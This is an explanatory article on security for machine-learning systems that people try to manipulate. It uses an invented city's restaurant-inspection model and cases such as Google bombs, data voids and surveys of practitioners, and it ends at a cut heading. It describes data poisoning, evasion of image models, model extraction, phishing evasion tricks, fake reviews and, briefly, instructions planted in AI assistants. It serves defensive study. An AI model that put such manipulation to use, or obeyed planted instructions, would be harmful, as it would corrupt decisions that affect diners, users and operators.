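# Sociotechnical security for machine learning: protecting predictive systems that people try to manipulate

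## Background: how a system that learns from data becomes a target

Sociotechnical security for machine learning is the practice of protecting software that learns from data, along with the people around it and the rules they work under. In machine learning, a program works out a rule from past examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. Banks use such software to judge loan applications, search engines use it to order web pages, and public agencies use it to decide where to send police officers or inspectors. Sociotechnical security draws equally on computer security, which developed to keep intruders out of machines, and on the study of media manipulation, where the people causing trouble are often ordinary users doing things that the site allows.

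The rule that the program works out is called a model. A predictive system includes the model, the data it learns from, the inputs it receives and the decisions that people make using its output. This matters for security because someone who wants a different decision can try to influence any of these parts, and the model's code is usually the hardest to reach. Researchers call this a sociotechnical system, meaning technology, people and rules considered as one system, because its behaviour depends on how they interact.

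### The parts of a predictive system

An invented city has 5,000 restaurants and enough inspectors to visit 100 of them a week. Visiting every restaurant would take 50 weeks, so the city uses a model to choose which ones to inspect. The model gives each restaurant a score from 0 to 100, using past inspections, public complaints and online reviews. In a given week, 100 restaurants score 70 or more. The inspectors visit all 100 and find serious violations in 40.

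To produce those scores, the invented city starts with a table that has one row for each past inspection, showing what the complaints and reviews looked like before the visit and what the inspector then found. In training, a program adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model's scores fit the recorded results as closely as possible. If restaurants whose reviews mention stomach trouble often failed their inspections, such reviews will raise the score. The weights reflect this correlation, but the model contains no explanation of it.

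After training, the model reads live inputs, which are this week's complaints and reviews, and outputs a score. People then decide how to use the score. Officials in the invented city chose to inspect at 70 but could have chosen 60. The city then retrains the model by adding the 100 new results to its table and fitting the model again. Only restaurants that the model selected can supply new results, so the system's outputs shape the data it later learns from, which engineers call a feedback loop. This selection also means the city knows that inspectors found 40 violations in 100 visits, but not how many violations there are among the other 4,900 restaurants.

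Engineers divide such a system more finely when they look for weaknesses. McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) wrote *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* as security engineers who want designers to build in protection from the start. In later slides, *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, McGraw (2021) drew a generic system as nine components joined by arrows. Each arrow is a data flow, a route by which information enters, moves through or leaves the system. The first component is raw data in the world, for which the slides list 13 risks, and McGraw calls data the most important aspect of machine learning security. Much of that raw data comes from outside the organisation that depends on it. In the invented city, municipal employees write the inspection records, but anyone with a telephone can make a complaint, and anyone with an account can post a review on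 a website that the city does not run.

### What access control was built to do

Computer security traditionally has three aims. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the information. Integrity means that the information stays correct and nobody changes it without permission. Availability means that people can use the information, or the service built on it, when they need it. The invented city would lose confidentiality if a complainant's name leaked to a restaurant owner, integrity if a clerk deleted a failed inspection for a bribe, and availability if the scoring server stopped working on the morning inspectors collect their lists.

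Access control is the oldest general tool for all three. Engineers developed it for shared computers, to protect each person's files from the other users. It identifies who is making a request, checks the request against a list of permissions, and allows or refuses it. An access restriction is a rule about who may read, change or query data, a model or a service. The early thinking about access control is still relevant. At a workshop recorded by the National Academies, the machine learning researcher Nicolas Papernot connected eight principles from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder on protecting information in computers with current work on securing models.

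The mechanism checks only permission, though. It cannot check whether a statement is true or why somebody made it. Suppose an owner in the invented city asks twenty friends to post cheerful reviews. Each friend has an account and every right to use it. Nobody has read a secret file or altered a record, yet the owner's score falls from 72 to 69 and the inspectors go elsewhere. Because no unauthorised change took place, the data still has integrity in the narrow sense, but it has lost the kind of integrity the city cares about, since the reviews are no longer good evidence about the kitchen. This is an example of manipulation, which means deliberately changing data or behaviour in order to change a prediction.

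Some services cannot avoid the problem because they exist to accept material from strangers. The running example in the textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* is an image-sharing site whose operators want a model to filter out calls for violence. The people with a motive to fool the filter are the site's own users, who have been invited to upload images. In *Machine Learning and Computer Security*, a description of a workshop held in December 2017, Steinhardt, Papernot and colleagues wrote that traditional security relies on well-defined models of attack, whereas a machine learning system lacks a clearly defined attack surface (the places where an attacker can act on it) because the source of its data is hard to trace.

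### Search engines and the price of a link

Search engines met this problem early, and in public. The first ones ranked pages by their content, for instance by counting how often the words of the query appeared, and spammers responded by filling pages with the right words. In 1998 two Stanford graduate students, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, proposed to look at something that a page's owner could not simply type: the links that other people had made to it. The paper describing their method, *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), promised to rate pages "objectively and mechanically" and so to measure human interest and attention. It compared the method to a surfer who wanders the web at random. In its usual form, the score of a page *p* is

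$$PR(p)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{q\to p}\frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}$$

where *N* is the number of pages on the web, the sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*, *L(q)* is the number of links on page *q*, and *d* is the chance that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping to a random page, commonly set at 0.85. A page with a score of 0.006 and three links therefore passes 0.85 × 0.002, or 0.0017, to each page it links to. Nothing in the formula registers why somebody placed the link.

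That omission did little harm while links were a by-product of people pointing each other to useful pages. Once Google used links to direct the attention of millions, a link was worth having for its own sake. The researcher danah boyd, founder of the institute Data & Society, opened the conference keynote *Your Data is Being Manipulated* (2017) with this change. PageRank was critical to Google's success, boyd said, but it did not stop people from interfering. It made search engine optimisation, the trade of getting pages to rank higher, more sophisticated.

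The keynote's main example is a "Google bomb", a coordinated effort to push a page up the search results for a chosen phrase. In 2003 US Senator Rick Santorum publicly compared homosexuality to bestiality and paedophilia. The journalist Dan Savage asked readers for a way to memorialise the scandal. One of them built a website that tied the senator's name to anal sex, and many others linked to it so that people searching for Santorum would find it.

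Google's response to a second bomb is better documented. According to Search Engine Land's *This day in search marketing history*, a search for "miserable failure" returned President George W. Bush's official page first from December 2003 until January 2007. Google (2005) explained that a number of webmasters were using the phrase to describe and link to that page. They were editing websites they had the right to edit, and the ranking program added up the links as designed. Security researchers call this abuse, which means causing harm by using a product in a way that its design permits, without breaking in. Guarding Google's servers more closely would not have prevented it. The webmasters had altered a public signal that other search companies also relied on. Search Engine Watch's *Googlebombing Now A "Prank" And Not Web's Opinion, Says Google* reported that the president's biography ranked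 first for the same phrase on Yahoo and Ask Jeeves, and ninth on MSN.

Google did not at first consider the manipulation an attack. Craig Silverstein, the company's director for technology, told the New York Times, in remarks that Snopes reproduces, that no user was harmed, because no other site had a clearly better claim to the phrase. "We just reflect the opinion on the Web," he said. By 2005 Google was condemning attempts to affect the "integrity" of its results, but it maintained that pranks did not affect the overall quality of the service and that it was reluctant to alter results by hand.

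The claim about overall quality was probably right, but it is a poor defence because an average over all queries barely changes when the results for one query do. Similarly, in the invented city, if one restaurant with a serious violation slips below 70, the inspectors find 39 violations in 99 visits, and the rate falls only from 40 percent to 39.4. No official would notice, and the high average would not protect the people who eat at that restaurant.

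Google eventually acted because people thought it was behind the bombs or endorsed them, its engineer Matt Cutts said in The New York Sun's *Google Updates Search Tactics, Says No More 'Google Bombs'*. The company changed its analysis of links so that the affected searches would typically return commentary about the bombs, and it put the number of well-known bombs at under a hundred (Google, 2007). The fix was only partial. By January 2008 a search for "failure" was again returning a White House page. Cutts conceded in *Detecting Googlebombs* that the detection program had not flagged the word, and added that the web's link structure changes over time. *Manipulating search engine algorithms* (Bar‐Ilan, 2007) reviewed specific successful bombs and concluded that the public can manipulate search results, which nobody, including Google, seems to have disputed.

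### Why useful signals draw interference

People also manipulate data outside search. "The moment that data has significant power, people try to mess with it," boyd said in a later talk, *danah boyd Closing Keynote NISO Plus 2020* (posted in 2023), adding that people had been doing so to the United States census since 1790. Another of the talk's examples is the Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps. Early owners shared their counts with family and had little reason to cheat. Then insurance schemes began to use the counts, and people strapped the wristbands to their dogs. The wristbands still counted steps as well as before, but the counts were no longer good evidence that their owners had walked. boyd gave no figures for how common the trick was.

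A signal is useful to a model's builder when it is easy to collect and correlates with something hard to observe directly. Links to a web page stood in for its quality, and restaurant reviews stand in for the state of the kitchen. Easy collection also helps people who want to manipulate the model, because a false signal takes about as little time to supply as an honest one.

Interference is even easier where data is scarce. Michael Golebiewski and boyd studied "data voids", search terms for which little material exists. Almost nobody had searched for Sutherland Springs, a small place in Texas, in the year before a gunman attacked people there on 5 November 2017. Searchers that day would at first have found automatically generated pages, such as property listings and census data. Far-right users tried to blame antifascists for the shooting. They posted on Reddit and Twitter, hoping to influence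 Google, and wrote to journalists while posing as curious citizens. A Newsweek reporter wrote what boyd considered a decent account of the attempt, under a headline that attributed the accusation to far-right media, but Google's display cut the headline short and removed the attribution. Although the reporter, the search engine and the searchers had all behaved normally, people who searched for the shooting in the first 24 hours saw the accusation without its attribution, under a news magazine's name.

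### From bought followers to training data

The 2017 keynote continues this history in three parts, each with a claim. The first is that people game any system that uses public signals, for fun, profit, politics, ideology and power. Social media had multiplied the targets. Anyone could buy followers, likes and comments on almost every major site for five dollars, boyd said. A scattered network of people pushed a twenty-year-old Rick Astley song up the charts as a joke, and many of them learned in the process how to make material spread. Others ran networks of fake accounts to promote the conspiracy theory "Pizzagate", hoping that journalists would amplify the story by denying it. This claim rests on events that had already happened, several of which the companies acknowledged.

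The second claim is that training data is exposed in the same way. Researchers and companies had long collected posts from Reddit and Twitter to train models that detect depression, rank news or hold a conversation. According to boyd, most engineers who did this believed they could clean the data by leaving out bad forums and bad words. boyd flatly rejects this in the keynote, because a filter for objectionable content does not stop people who guess what engineers will filter and write posts that avoid it. Security researchers use the term poisoning for placing data where a model will learn from it, so that its later behaviour changes.

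Here boyd distinguished deliberate manipulation from unplanned prejudice in the data, two problems that builders easily confuse. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had found that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal record checks. Nobody had planned this. Searchers clicked on such advertisements more often beside those names, and the advertising system learned from the clicks. A manipulator exploits the same learning process on purpose and, unlike a prejudice in old data, adapts when the builder responds.

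The second claim had less evidence behind it in 2017, and boyd acknowledged that most successful attacks of this kind were still happening in research. The keynote's one experiment is also a poor example of the claim. Papernot and colleagues had altered pictures of stop signs so that a neural network reported a yield sign while a person still saw a stop sign. This is evasion, which means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it, without changing the training data. The experiment does support the broader point that a model can fail on material that looks ordinary to people. A closer precedent was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to repeat racist messages. O'Reilly's *You created a machine learning application. Now make sure it's secure* discusses Tay alongside the spread of fake news through recommendation systems. It credits boyd with the argument that such incidents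 are deliberate corruption of data and should be treated as security problems rather than as isolated pranks or errors.

The third claim is that builders need to test their systems as an adversary would. Software companies had given up much of their internal testing for the "perpetual beta", in which they release an unfinished product and let the public find the faults. According to boyd, this cannot work when some of the public are attackers, and people who found a fault had no private way to report it and no incentive to do so. Anyone building a system on data should ask "how that data can be corrupted, by whom, and for what purpose."

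The keynote cited as a hopeful sign generative adversarial networks, in which one program is trained to produce content that tricks another into accepting it. The comparison is limited because a restaurant owner has something to gain in the outside world and neither program does. Other proposals were more directly relevant: audits of datasets, tools to monitor how a system changes after release, and inviting "white hat trolls", people skilled at online mischief who would interfere with a system to help its owners. The last idea came from boyd's colleague Matt Goerzen, who later wrote a sociotechnical security framework with Elizabeth Anne Watkins and Gabrielle Lim.

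In the same month, in an interview for Carnegie Council's *The Risks and Rewards of Big Data, Algorithms, and Machine Learning* (2017), boyd described big data as a mythology, the belief that collecting more information about more people can solve problems that people have never been able to solve. That belief also matters for security, because a builder who thinks more data will make up for bad data has a reason to collect more from sources that strangers control.

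### The subject reaches the machine learning conferences

By 2018 boyd was presenting these concerns to technical audiences. According to the abstract of a March lecture, *Vulnerabilities in a Sociotechnical Society* (Columbia University, 2018), data-driven systems often depend on everyday people "who may not act as expected", and others try to manipulate the data for personal, political and economic reasons. On 7 December boyd gave a keynote, *A Sociotechnical Approach to Security in Machine Learning* (2018), at a workshop in Montreal held alongside NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The programme (NeurIPS, 2018) lists the keynote first in a session on "ML security and society", directly before a talk on law and adversarial machine learning. The surrounding sessions covered provable defences, attacks and interpretability, and formal verification.

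The workshop's organisers wrote that such systems are exposed because machine learning algorithms "were designed for deployment in benign environments", and they pointed to the assumption that training and test data are independent and identically distributed. Under this assumption, every past example and future case is a separate draw from one unchanging source. If that holds, a model's performance on unseen examples is a fair estimate of how it will do next week. It stops holding when the people whose cases the model predicts learn what it responds to and change the data they supply. Suppose the invented city measured its 40 violations in 100 visits before any owner knew that reviews counted. The figure was accurate for those weeks, but the city can't use it to estimate what the inspectors will find once the owners know.

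## Deciding what to protect and which threats come first

Before the invented city pays for any defence, someone there should write down what it is protecting, who might change the data, what they would gain and what they could do. Security engineers call this a threat model. Machine learning researchers usually describe an attacker by goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*). A restaurant owner's goal might be to avoid an inspection. The owner knows that reviews affect the score, can recruit friends to write them, and prefers this to bribing a clerk because it is cheaper and safer.

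Most guides to threat modelling begin with the software. The engineer draws its components, marks the sensitive data and looks for points where a trusted program accepts information from a less trusted one. The Nexus of Privacy's *Social threat modeling* criticises a well-known guide of this kind, from the Open Web Application Security Project, for including little about people. In the invented city, an engineer following such a guide would examine the scoring server and the clerks' passwords but leave out the diners. A threat model for a predictive system therefore also needs to include whom the defence is for and which ordinary behaviour it must not prevent.

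### Protecting a community instead of a machine

Scholars of international relations call the thing that a security policy is meant to protect its "referent object". For a defence ministry this is the state, and for a computer security team it is usually an information system with a clear boundary. In *Entanglements and Exploits*, Goerzen, Watkins and Lim (2019) argue that neither choice suits social media, where malicious actors exploit the connections between technical and social systems that were once separate. Their framework, Sociotechnical Security, replaces the bounded system with the communities that take part in a technology. It also focuses on threats that emerge from the interplay between actors, such as the false accusation after the Sutherland Springs shooting.

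The choice of what to protect determines what counts as a failure. Suppose the invented city skips a restaurant's inspection because the owner's friends posted twenty cheerful reviews. That is a failure if the city is protecting diners, but not if it is protecting its scoring system, since the reviews are valid input. Goerzen and colleagues call their paper exploratory, and anyone who applies the framework soon has to decide who belongs to the "community". Owners take part in the inspection system as much as diners do, and a defence that helps one group can harm the other.

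Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, made a related argument to computer security researchers, also in August 2019. In the abstract of the keynote, *Tackling the Trust and Safety Crisis* (2019), Stamos compared the industry's inability to build safe products with its inability to write secure software twenty years earlier, when it didn't know how. Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security* describes the talk's main diagram, a triangle with "InfoSec" in the small tip and "Abuse" across the wide base. Stamos told the audience that they had dedicated their careers to the tip, but that most people harmed by technology are harmed by what is in the base.

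*Introduction to Trust and Safety*, a later textbook by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn, draws the line between the two more exactly. It classes an intruder extracting private information from a company's database as an information security problem, because the intruder broke a control. A person who sends a harmful message has broken no control, since the same database stores the message accurately and the site shows it correctly to its recipient. The book's larger example is the Russian Internet Research Agency, whose staff ran hundreds of fake American accounts on Facebook around the 2016 election and spent about $100,000 on advertisements. The campaign involved hacking elsewhere, but on Facebook the agency used only ordinary features.

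The triangle had no numbers on it and reflected the judgement of someone who had run security at Yahoo and Facebook. The nearest available count supports it only loosely. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) sorted 133 cases that the public AI Incident Database received between May and November 2025. It classified 81 of them (61 percent) as misuse and seven as supply chain problems. But the study links the misuse figure to the spread of generative AI tools, so many of those cases probably have little to do with people manipulating a prediction.

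### Whose security, and where security ends

Goerzen and Coleman accept Stamos's distinction and then ask who benefits from security. Their main case is the attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. The gunman streamed it on Facebook and posted the link on 8chan, a message board popular with white supremacists. He put spaces in the link so that viewers had to reassemble it by hand, which kept Facebook from seeing where they came from. Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from floods of hostile traffic, helped keep 8chan online. Its protection was technically good security, but it benefited a site whose users endangered other people. Cloudflare dropped 8chan only after two more shootings linked to the site.

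Goerzen and Coleman also write that a company's business model may be its "foundational vulnerability", since a site that earns money from attention has reason to promote whatever gets attention. Because a company's security staff are rarely free to say this, Goerzen and Coleman want activists and other outsiders to press companies, as hackers pressed Microsoft in the 1990s.

If the business model is a security matter, almost anything could be. Coles-Kemp (2020), in *Inclusive Security*, goes further and argues that a security analysis should include the harm a technology does to its own users, whether or not anyone intended it. Such a wide definition creates two problems. A small security team can't investigate every harm, and the word "security" can lend authority to whoever uses it. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) makes the second point about AI companies, describing how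 they acknowledge a public concern and then point to protective work already under way, such as red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Critics call this security theatre.

Stamos and colleagues tell companies to rank abuses by how much harm each does, how common it is and how far their product is responsible for it, instead of following press coverage. They add that companies neglect abuse in languages their executives don't speak. Companies can use this ranking to decide which abuses to address first, but not to decide when they have done enough.

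A threat model for a predictive system can reasonably be limited to harms caused deliberately by somebody who would adapt to a defence, and harms caused by the defence itself. This excludes unplanned prejudice in old data, which doesn't adapt, though it may be the worse problem. Practitioners often confuse deliberate harms with accidental ones. In the survey reported in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), two people who said that someone had circumvented their systems described image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and doubted that anyone had intended them.

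### Behaviour that has to survive the defence

Parkin and Chua (2020), in *Refining the Blunt Instruments of Cybersecurity*, address the second half of that boundary, harm from the defence. Honest users and attackers log in through the same page and often do the same things there, so a control that stops attackers tends to obstruct honest users too. Parkin and Chua found that risk-management standards cover in detail how a threat would affect an asset but give far less detail on how the control would affect it. They propose listing legitimate behaviour as an asset in its own right, alongside the data and the servers.

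One of their examples is Google, which gave employees physical tokens for logging in. A criminal who tricks an employee into typing a password still can't get in without the token, so staff can keep opening links in email, as their jobs require. Another example concerns British police, who may need to keep a victim's phone while they search it for evidence of domestic abuse. Some forces lend the victim another phone so the victim can still call for help. In both cases, someone identified the useful behaviour before choosing the control.

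Suppose the invented city receives 1,000 reviews in a month, of which owners bought 50. New accounts posted 200 reviews, including 40 of the bought ones. If the city ignores every new account, it discards 40 bought reviews and 160 honest ones, many of them from tourists who would never telephone a city office. The city might do better to have a clerk look at any restaurant that receives several reviews from new accounts in one day.

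Complaints need more care, because the people with the best information may also face the most risk. A cook who reports rats in the kitchen could lose the job. *SoK* (2021), a review of 85 papers on users who face unusual risks, identified ten circumstances that make digital threats worse, including stigma and access to a sensitive resource. If the invented city demanded proof of identity from every complainant, it would stop some malicious rivals but also deter the cook. Coles-Kemp describes a milder version of this problem in banking, where people without the right documents find identity checks hostile and turn to relatives for help, which can leave them more vulnerable.

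### When manipulation is self-defence

So far we have assumed that the person manipulating the prediction is in the wrong. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) dispute that assumption in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, using facial recognition as their example. In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, announced a programme to make machine learning "incapable of being deceived". Albert and colleagues ask who would be doing the deceiving. Facial recognition software can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so an engineer who enables it to recognise people through masks exposes both.

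The standard attacks on machine learning models can also have honest uses, and a defence against an attack blocks those uses too. Someone who tests whether a particular photograph was in a model's training data may be gathering evidence for a lawsuit against the company that took it. Photographers at a protest can alter their pictures slightly to stop police software from identifying the people in them. Model extraction, which means rebuilding a model's behaviour from its answers to many queries, may be one of the few ways for an outsider to learn whether a lender's model takes race or gender into account.

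Bogdan Kulynych, Rebekah Overdorf, Carmela Troncoso and Seda Gürses named this kind of resistance "protective optimization technologies" in 2020. These tools let people harmed by a system change its results from outside, without the operator's cooperation. The argument for them is strongest where people can't opt out, had no say in the system and have nobody to appeal to.

Albert and colleagues also warn of an arms race. In their hypothetical scenario, protesters cover their faces and the state buys software that recognises covered faces. The protesters then wear patterned clothing and later specially printed glasses, and the state ends up identifying people by their gait or their irises. Trying to secure the first system has led to more surveillance than there was at the start. They concede that this may seem far-fetched, but they cite existing research for almost every step.

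There are good arguments on the other side. The tools work equally well for people with bad motives, and an operator who leaves a weakness open for protesters leaves it open for everyone. Evasion can also harm third parties, as when a restaurant owner evades an inspection and the customers suffer, whereas a protester who evades a camera mainly harms the camera's owner. Even honest self-defence can damage the data. Suppose a rival's false complaints push a clean restaurant's score in the invented city from 64 to 73, and its owner asks regular customers to post reviews, which bring it back to 69. The reviews are all true, but regulars already like the restaurant, so the score now reflects whom the owner asked.

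Albert and colleagues place the decision earlier, when a system is sold and put to use. They recommend that vendors refuse to harden systems for clients who would use them against peaceful protest, and that engineers ask how a product will be used before they secure it. They admit that such voluntary rules have done little to restrain the spyware trade. For a system with a legitimate purpose, like food inspection, the more practical conclusion is that the operator owes people a remedy that is quicker than manipulation. An owner who can get a clerk to examine a suspicious complaint within two days has less need to recruit regular customers.

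### What real attackers do

No organisation has the budget to defend against everyone who might interfere with its system. In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, Norton and other companies, argue that researchers have ranked threats by what is mathematically possible, whereas attackers and defenders both go by cost. Gradients show how a model's output responds to each small change in the input. An attacker can use them to find an alteration that changes the model's answer but is too slight for a person to notice. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues examined from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 89 percent considered only deep learning, the family of models where this technique works best, and only 20 percent experimented on real systems.

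They compare this research with three case studies. The first describes how Facebook stops spam. A post reaches the models that examine its content only after the spammer has passed checks for automated activity, fake accounts and behaviour unlike that of ordinary users, in that order. Academic researchers usually attack the content models. A spammer whom Facebook blocks typically can't tell which check was responsible, and so can't improve by trial and error as easily as the researchers assume. The case study doesn't measure how much spam gets through.

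For the second, a security company gave the researchers access to phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the company's detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that looked like attempts to fool the image models. The tricks were crude, and phishers have used similar ones for decades. The most common were changing the style of the company name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Some pages left the logo out.

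Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that no one had used gradients, since only the attacker would know. Their sample would also have missed really skilful forgeries. It came from pages that the detector had classified with low confidence, and the detector would have classified such a forgery as harmless with high confidence, so no analyst would have seen it. The study shows that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, which is enough to put them first, but it can't show that sophisticated ones are rare.

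The third case is a 2021 contest in which teams had to alter ten phishing pages to get them all past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams fully succeeded. The winners needed 320 queries to the detectors and the fourth team 9,982, so by query count, the usual academic measure, the winning attack was far more efficient. But the two winners took the full 42 days and relied on deep knowledge of how web pages work, while one person working alone finished third after 12 days with 608 queries. The 42 days overstate the winners' work, since they deliberately waited to see how others did. Still, the query count doesn't measure the time and skill that a criminal would also need.

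They derive a procedure from this. The defender estimates the attacker's benefit and cost to judge how likely an attack is, combines that likelihood with the damage to get the risk, and pays for a defence only if the risk justifies it. Suppose the invented city expects 30 owners a year to buy reviews and escape an inspection, with an average harm to diners of $2,000 each time. The risk is $60,000 a year. A clerk who costs $40,000 and catches half of the cases prevents only $30,000 of harm, so the city should look for a cheaper defence. The result depends on whose losses the city counts. If it counted only its own, the risk would be close to zero and no defence would be worth buying.

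In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of a network intrusion detection model against an attacker who knows everything about it. They call such knowledge "highly unrealistic" in practice, but assume it because they reason that a defence that survives this attacker has even more value against weaker ones. This worst-case reasoning is sound for testing a design, but it doesn't help a city decide what to fix first.

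The ranking also depends on what attacks cost, which changes over time. In 2022 the head of AI at the security company Sophos said that the expensive part of such an attack was building a tool to produce many varied examples. Defenders should check whether that is still true. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) finds the same preference among people who attack AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. These attackers still favour phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers, and few more elaborate attacks are on record. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues as part of its evidence, so it is only partly independent confirmation. It also recommends preparing for the rarer attacks, because an agent could do so much damage.

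### What practitioners report

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) found from interviews with 28 organisations that most lacked the means to protect their machine learning or respond to an attack on it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes an earlier study in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important, but 24 percent had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers named.

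In a 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 24 of 139 practitioners (17.3 percent) said that someone had circumvented their AI systems. Nine of the 24 gave too little detail to interpret, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power. Only five described an attack on machine learning, and two of those were the doubtful vehicle errors. One of the remaining three was vague. In the other two, job seekers had flooded a recruitment system to find out what it rewarded, and a partner company's workers, who feared that automation would replace them, had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Both groups were legitimate participants in the systems they interfered with, and neither needed gradient-based methods.

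In a larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), 271 practitioners reported what outsiders could access. Only 6.6 percent said that outsiders had access to the training data, 32.8 percent let them submit queries and see the results, and 25.1 percent gave them no access. Researchers tend to assume that attackers have more access than this. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, they assumed that the attacker could alter between 10 and 30 percent of the data. But the 6.6 percent figure understates the exposure, because a tenth of the practitioners who kept their training data closed had collected more than three quarters of it from public sources, where outsiders could have altered it beforehand. The invented city faces the same risk with its reviews.

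More recent surveys are scarce and small. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, questioned 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with an education in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while an education in machine learning made no detectable difference. The second result means very little with only 12 people. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews about language model use with staff who monitor company networks. The interviewers first asked the staff for their own concerns, then presented five risks, because security experts might not have thought of dangers specific to these models.

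That precaution points to the main gap in all such studies, which is that people can't report an attack they failed to notice or had no name for. The samples are also narrow. Grosse and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and online groups for both surveys, and about three quarters of the companies in the second had their headquarters in Europe or North America. Some people declined to take part in the first because they felt they knew too little, which probably made the sample better informed than the profession as a whole. The surveys also covered only the builders' side, not the people the models assess, who would know most about manipulation but have the least reason to admit to it.

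Incident records have a different bias, because they depend on what journalists, users and researchers submit. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, it held over 1,600 reports. Their search for "evasion" returned two results, and their search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. By March 2026, the database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 separate incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Neither total shows how often attacks happen, because nobody knows how many went unreported.

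### A threat model for the restaurant inspections

The invented city can fit a first threat model on one page. The city wants diners to be able to eat safely, so it must protect the link between a restaurant's score and the state of its kitchen. It also owes owners a fair score. The table includes diners too, because the people the city protects can also misuse the system.

| People | What some of them may want | What they can do | What the defence must leave possible |
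|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | To avoid a visit | Buy reviews or recruit friends to post them | Inviting honest reviews and disputing false complaints |
| Rivals | To send inspectors to a competitor | Make false complaints and post reviews that mention illness | Reporting a hazard that they have really seen |
| Diners | A refund or revenge | Threaten an owner with a bad review | Complaining quickly, anonymously and in any language |
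| Inspectors | An easier round, or a bribe | Record a pass without a full check, or warn an owner | Departing from the list when they see a danger |

Reviews bought by owners come first. If a failed inspection costs an owner $8,000 and twenty bought reviews cost $100, an owner who expects to fail has a strong reason to pay, and the diners bear the harm. Rivals can file complaints just as easily, but each complaint usually wastes only one of the week's 100 visits, so these come second unless they start arriving in large numbers. A dishonest inspector risks a job and perhaps prison, which should make the offence rarer, but each case would do more damage because the false result clears a dangerous kitchen and then enters the data the model learns from. The city should put this threat third and have a second inspector check a few passes each month.

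The lowest priority is an outsider who uses the model's weights to compute the ideal wording of a review. That person would first have to obtain the weights, and could get the same result with the help of twenty friends. The city should revisit this order whenever the system or the prices change. If it began to use a language model to summarise the reviews, it would have to add planted instructions to the list, since companies already plant promotional ones in AI assistants.

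## Mapping the data flows and judging what access restrictions prevent

The invented city has decided whom it is worried about, and now it needs a map of its data flows to find where those people can reach its system. Most organisations already record who has permission to change each file. A predictive system also needs a record of who can influence each part, whether or not they have permission to change it. For example, no owner in the invented city has permission to change a score, but twenty positive reviews will change one.

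### Drawing the map

An engineer can map the data flows most easily by starting from the decision and working backwards. The inspectors' weekly list comes from scores, which the model computes from features. A feature is a number that the city derives from raw material, such as how many reviews in the past month mentioned illness. The sources here are complaints and reviews, and the engineer traces each one back to the people behind it. The map also includes the labels the model learned from, which are the recorded answers that training tries to match. In the invented city, these are the inspectors' findings. The last path on the map runs from the inspections back to the training table, because each week's 100 visits produce new labels.

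Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues took a similarly wide view in a 2016 review of attacks on machine learning, also titled *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). They followed data from collection, through processing and the model, to the action somebody takes on the output, and treated every stage as a possible point of attack. They also distinguished write access to the training data, which lets an attacker corrupt the model, from read access, which lets an attacker build an imitation of it. The city should therefore also note who can read each part.

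Permissions are quick to look up in the server's settings, but finding out who can influence the scores takes more work. An engineer can copy the system, add twenty favourable reviews of one restaurant to the copy and see what happens to its score. Asking the staff also helps. A clerk who answers the telephone may know that the same three people complain about the same restaurant every week, which no settings file records.

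| Part of the invented system | Who has permission to write to it | Who can influence it in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Source: reviews | Anyone with an account on the review site | Owners, friends, rivals, paid writers, and the site's staff, who choose which reviews to hide |
| Source: complaints | The clerks who record them | Anyone with a telephone |
| Labels: inspection results | Inspectors | Inspectors, and owners who bribe them or hear of a visit in advance |
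| Features: counts of complaints and reviews | The city's engineer | Everyone who influences a source |
| Model: the weights | The city's engineer | Everyone who influences a label or a feature before the next retraining |
| Output: scores and the weekly list | The engineer, and the officials who set the threshold at 70 | Everyone who influences the features or the weights |
| Return path: new rows in the training table | The clerk who enters the results | Anyone who moves a restaurant across the threshold |

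The two columns differ most for the weights. One engineer has permission to change them, but anyone who posts a review before the next retraining can influence them slightly, which makes poisoning possible. The return path is easier to overlook. Nobody has permission to keep a restaurant out of the training table, but anyone who pushes its score below 70 does so, because the restaurant then goes uninspected and produces no label. The map also shows that the city's features change if the review site adjusts its spam filter, a dependence the city may not have known about.

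### The flows that learning adds

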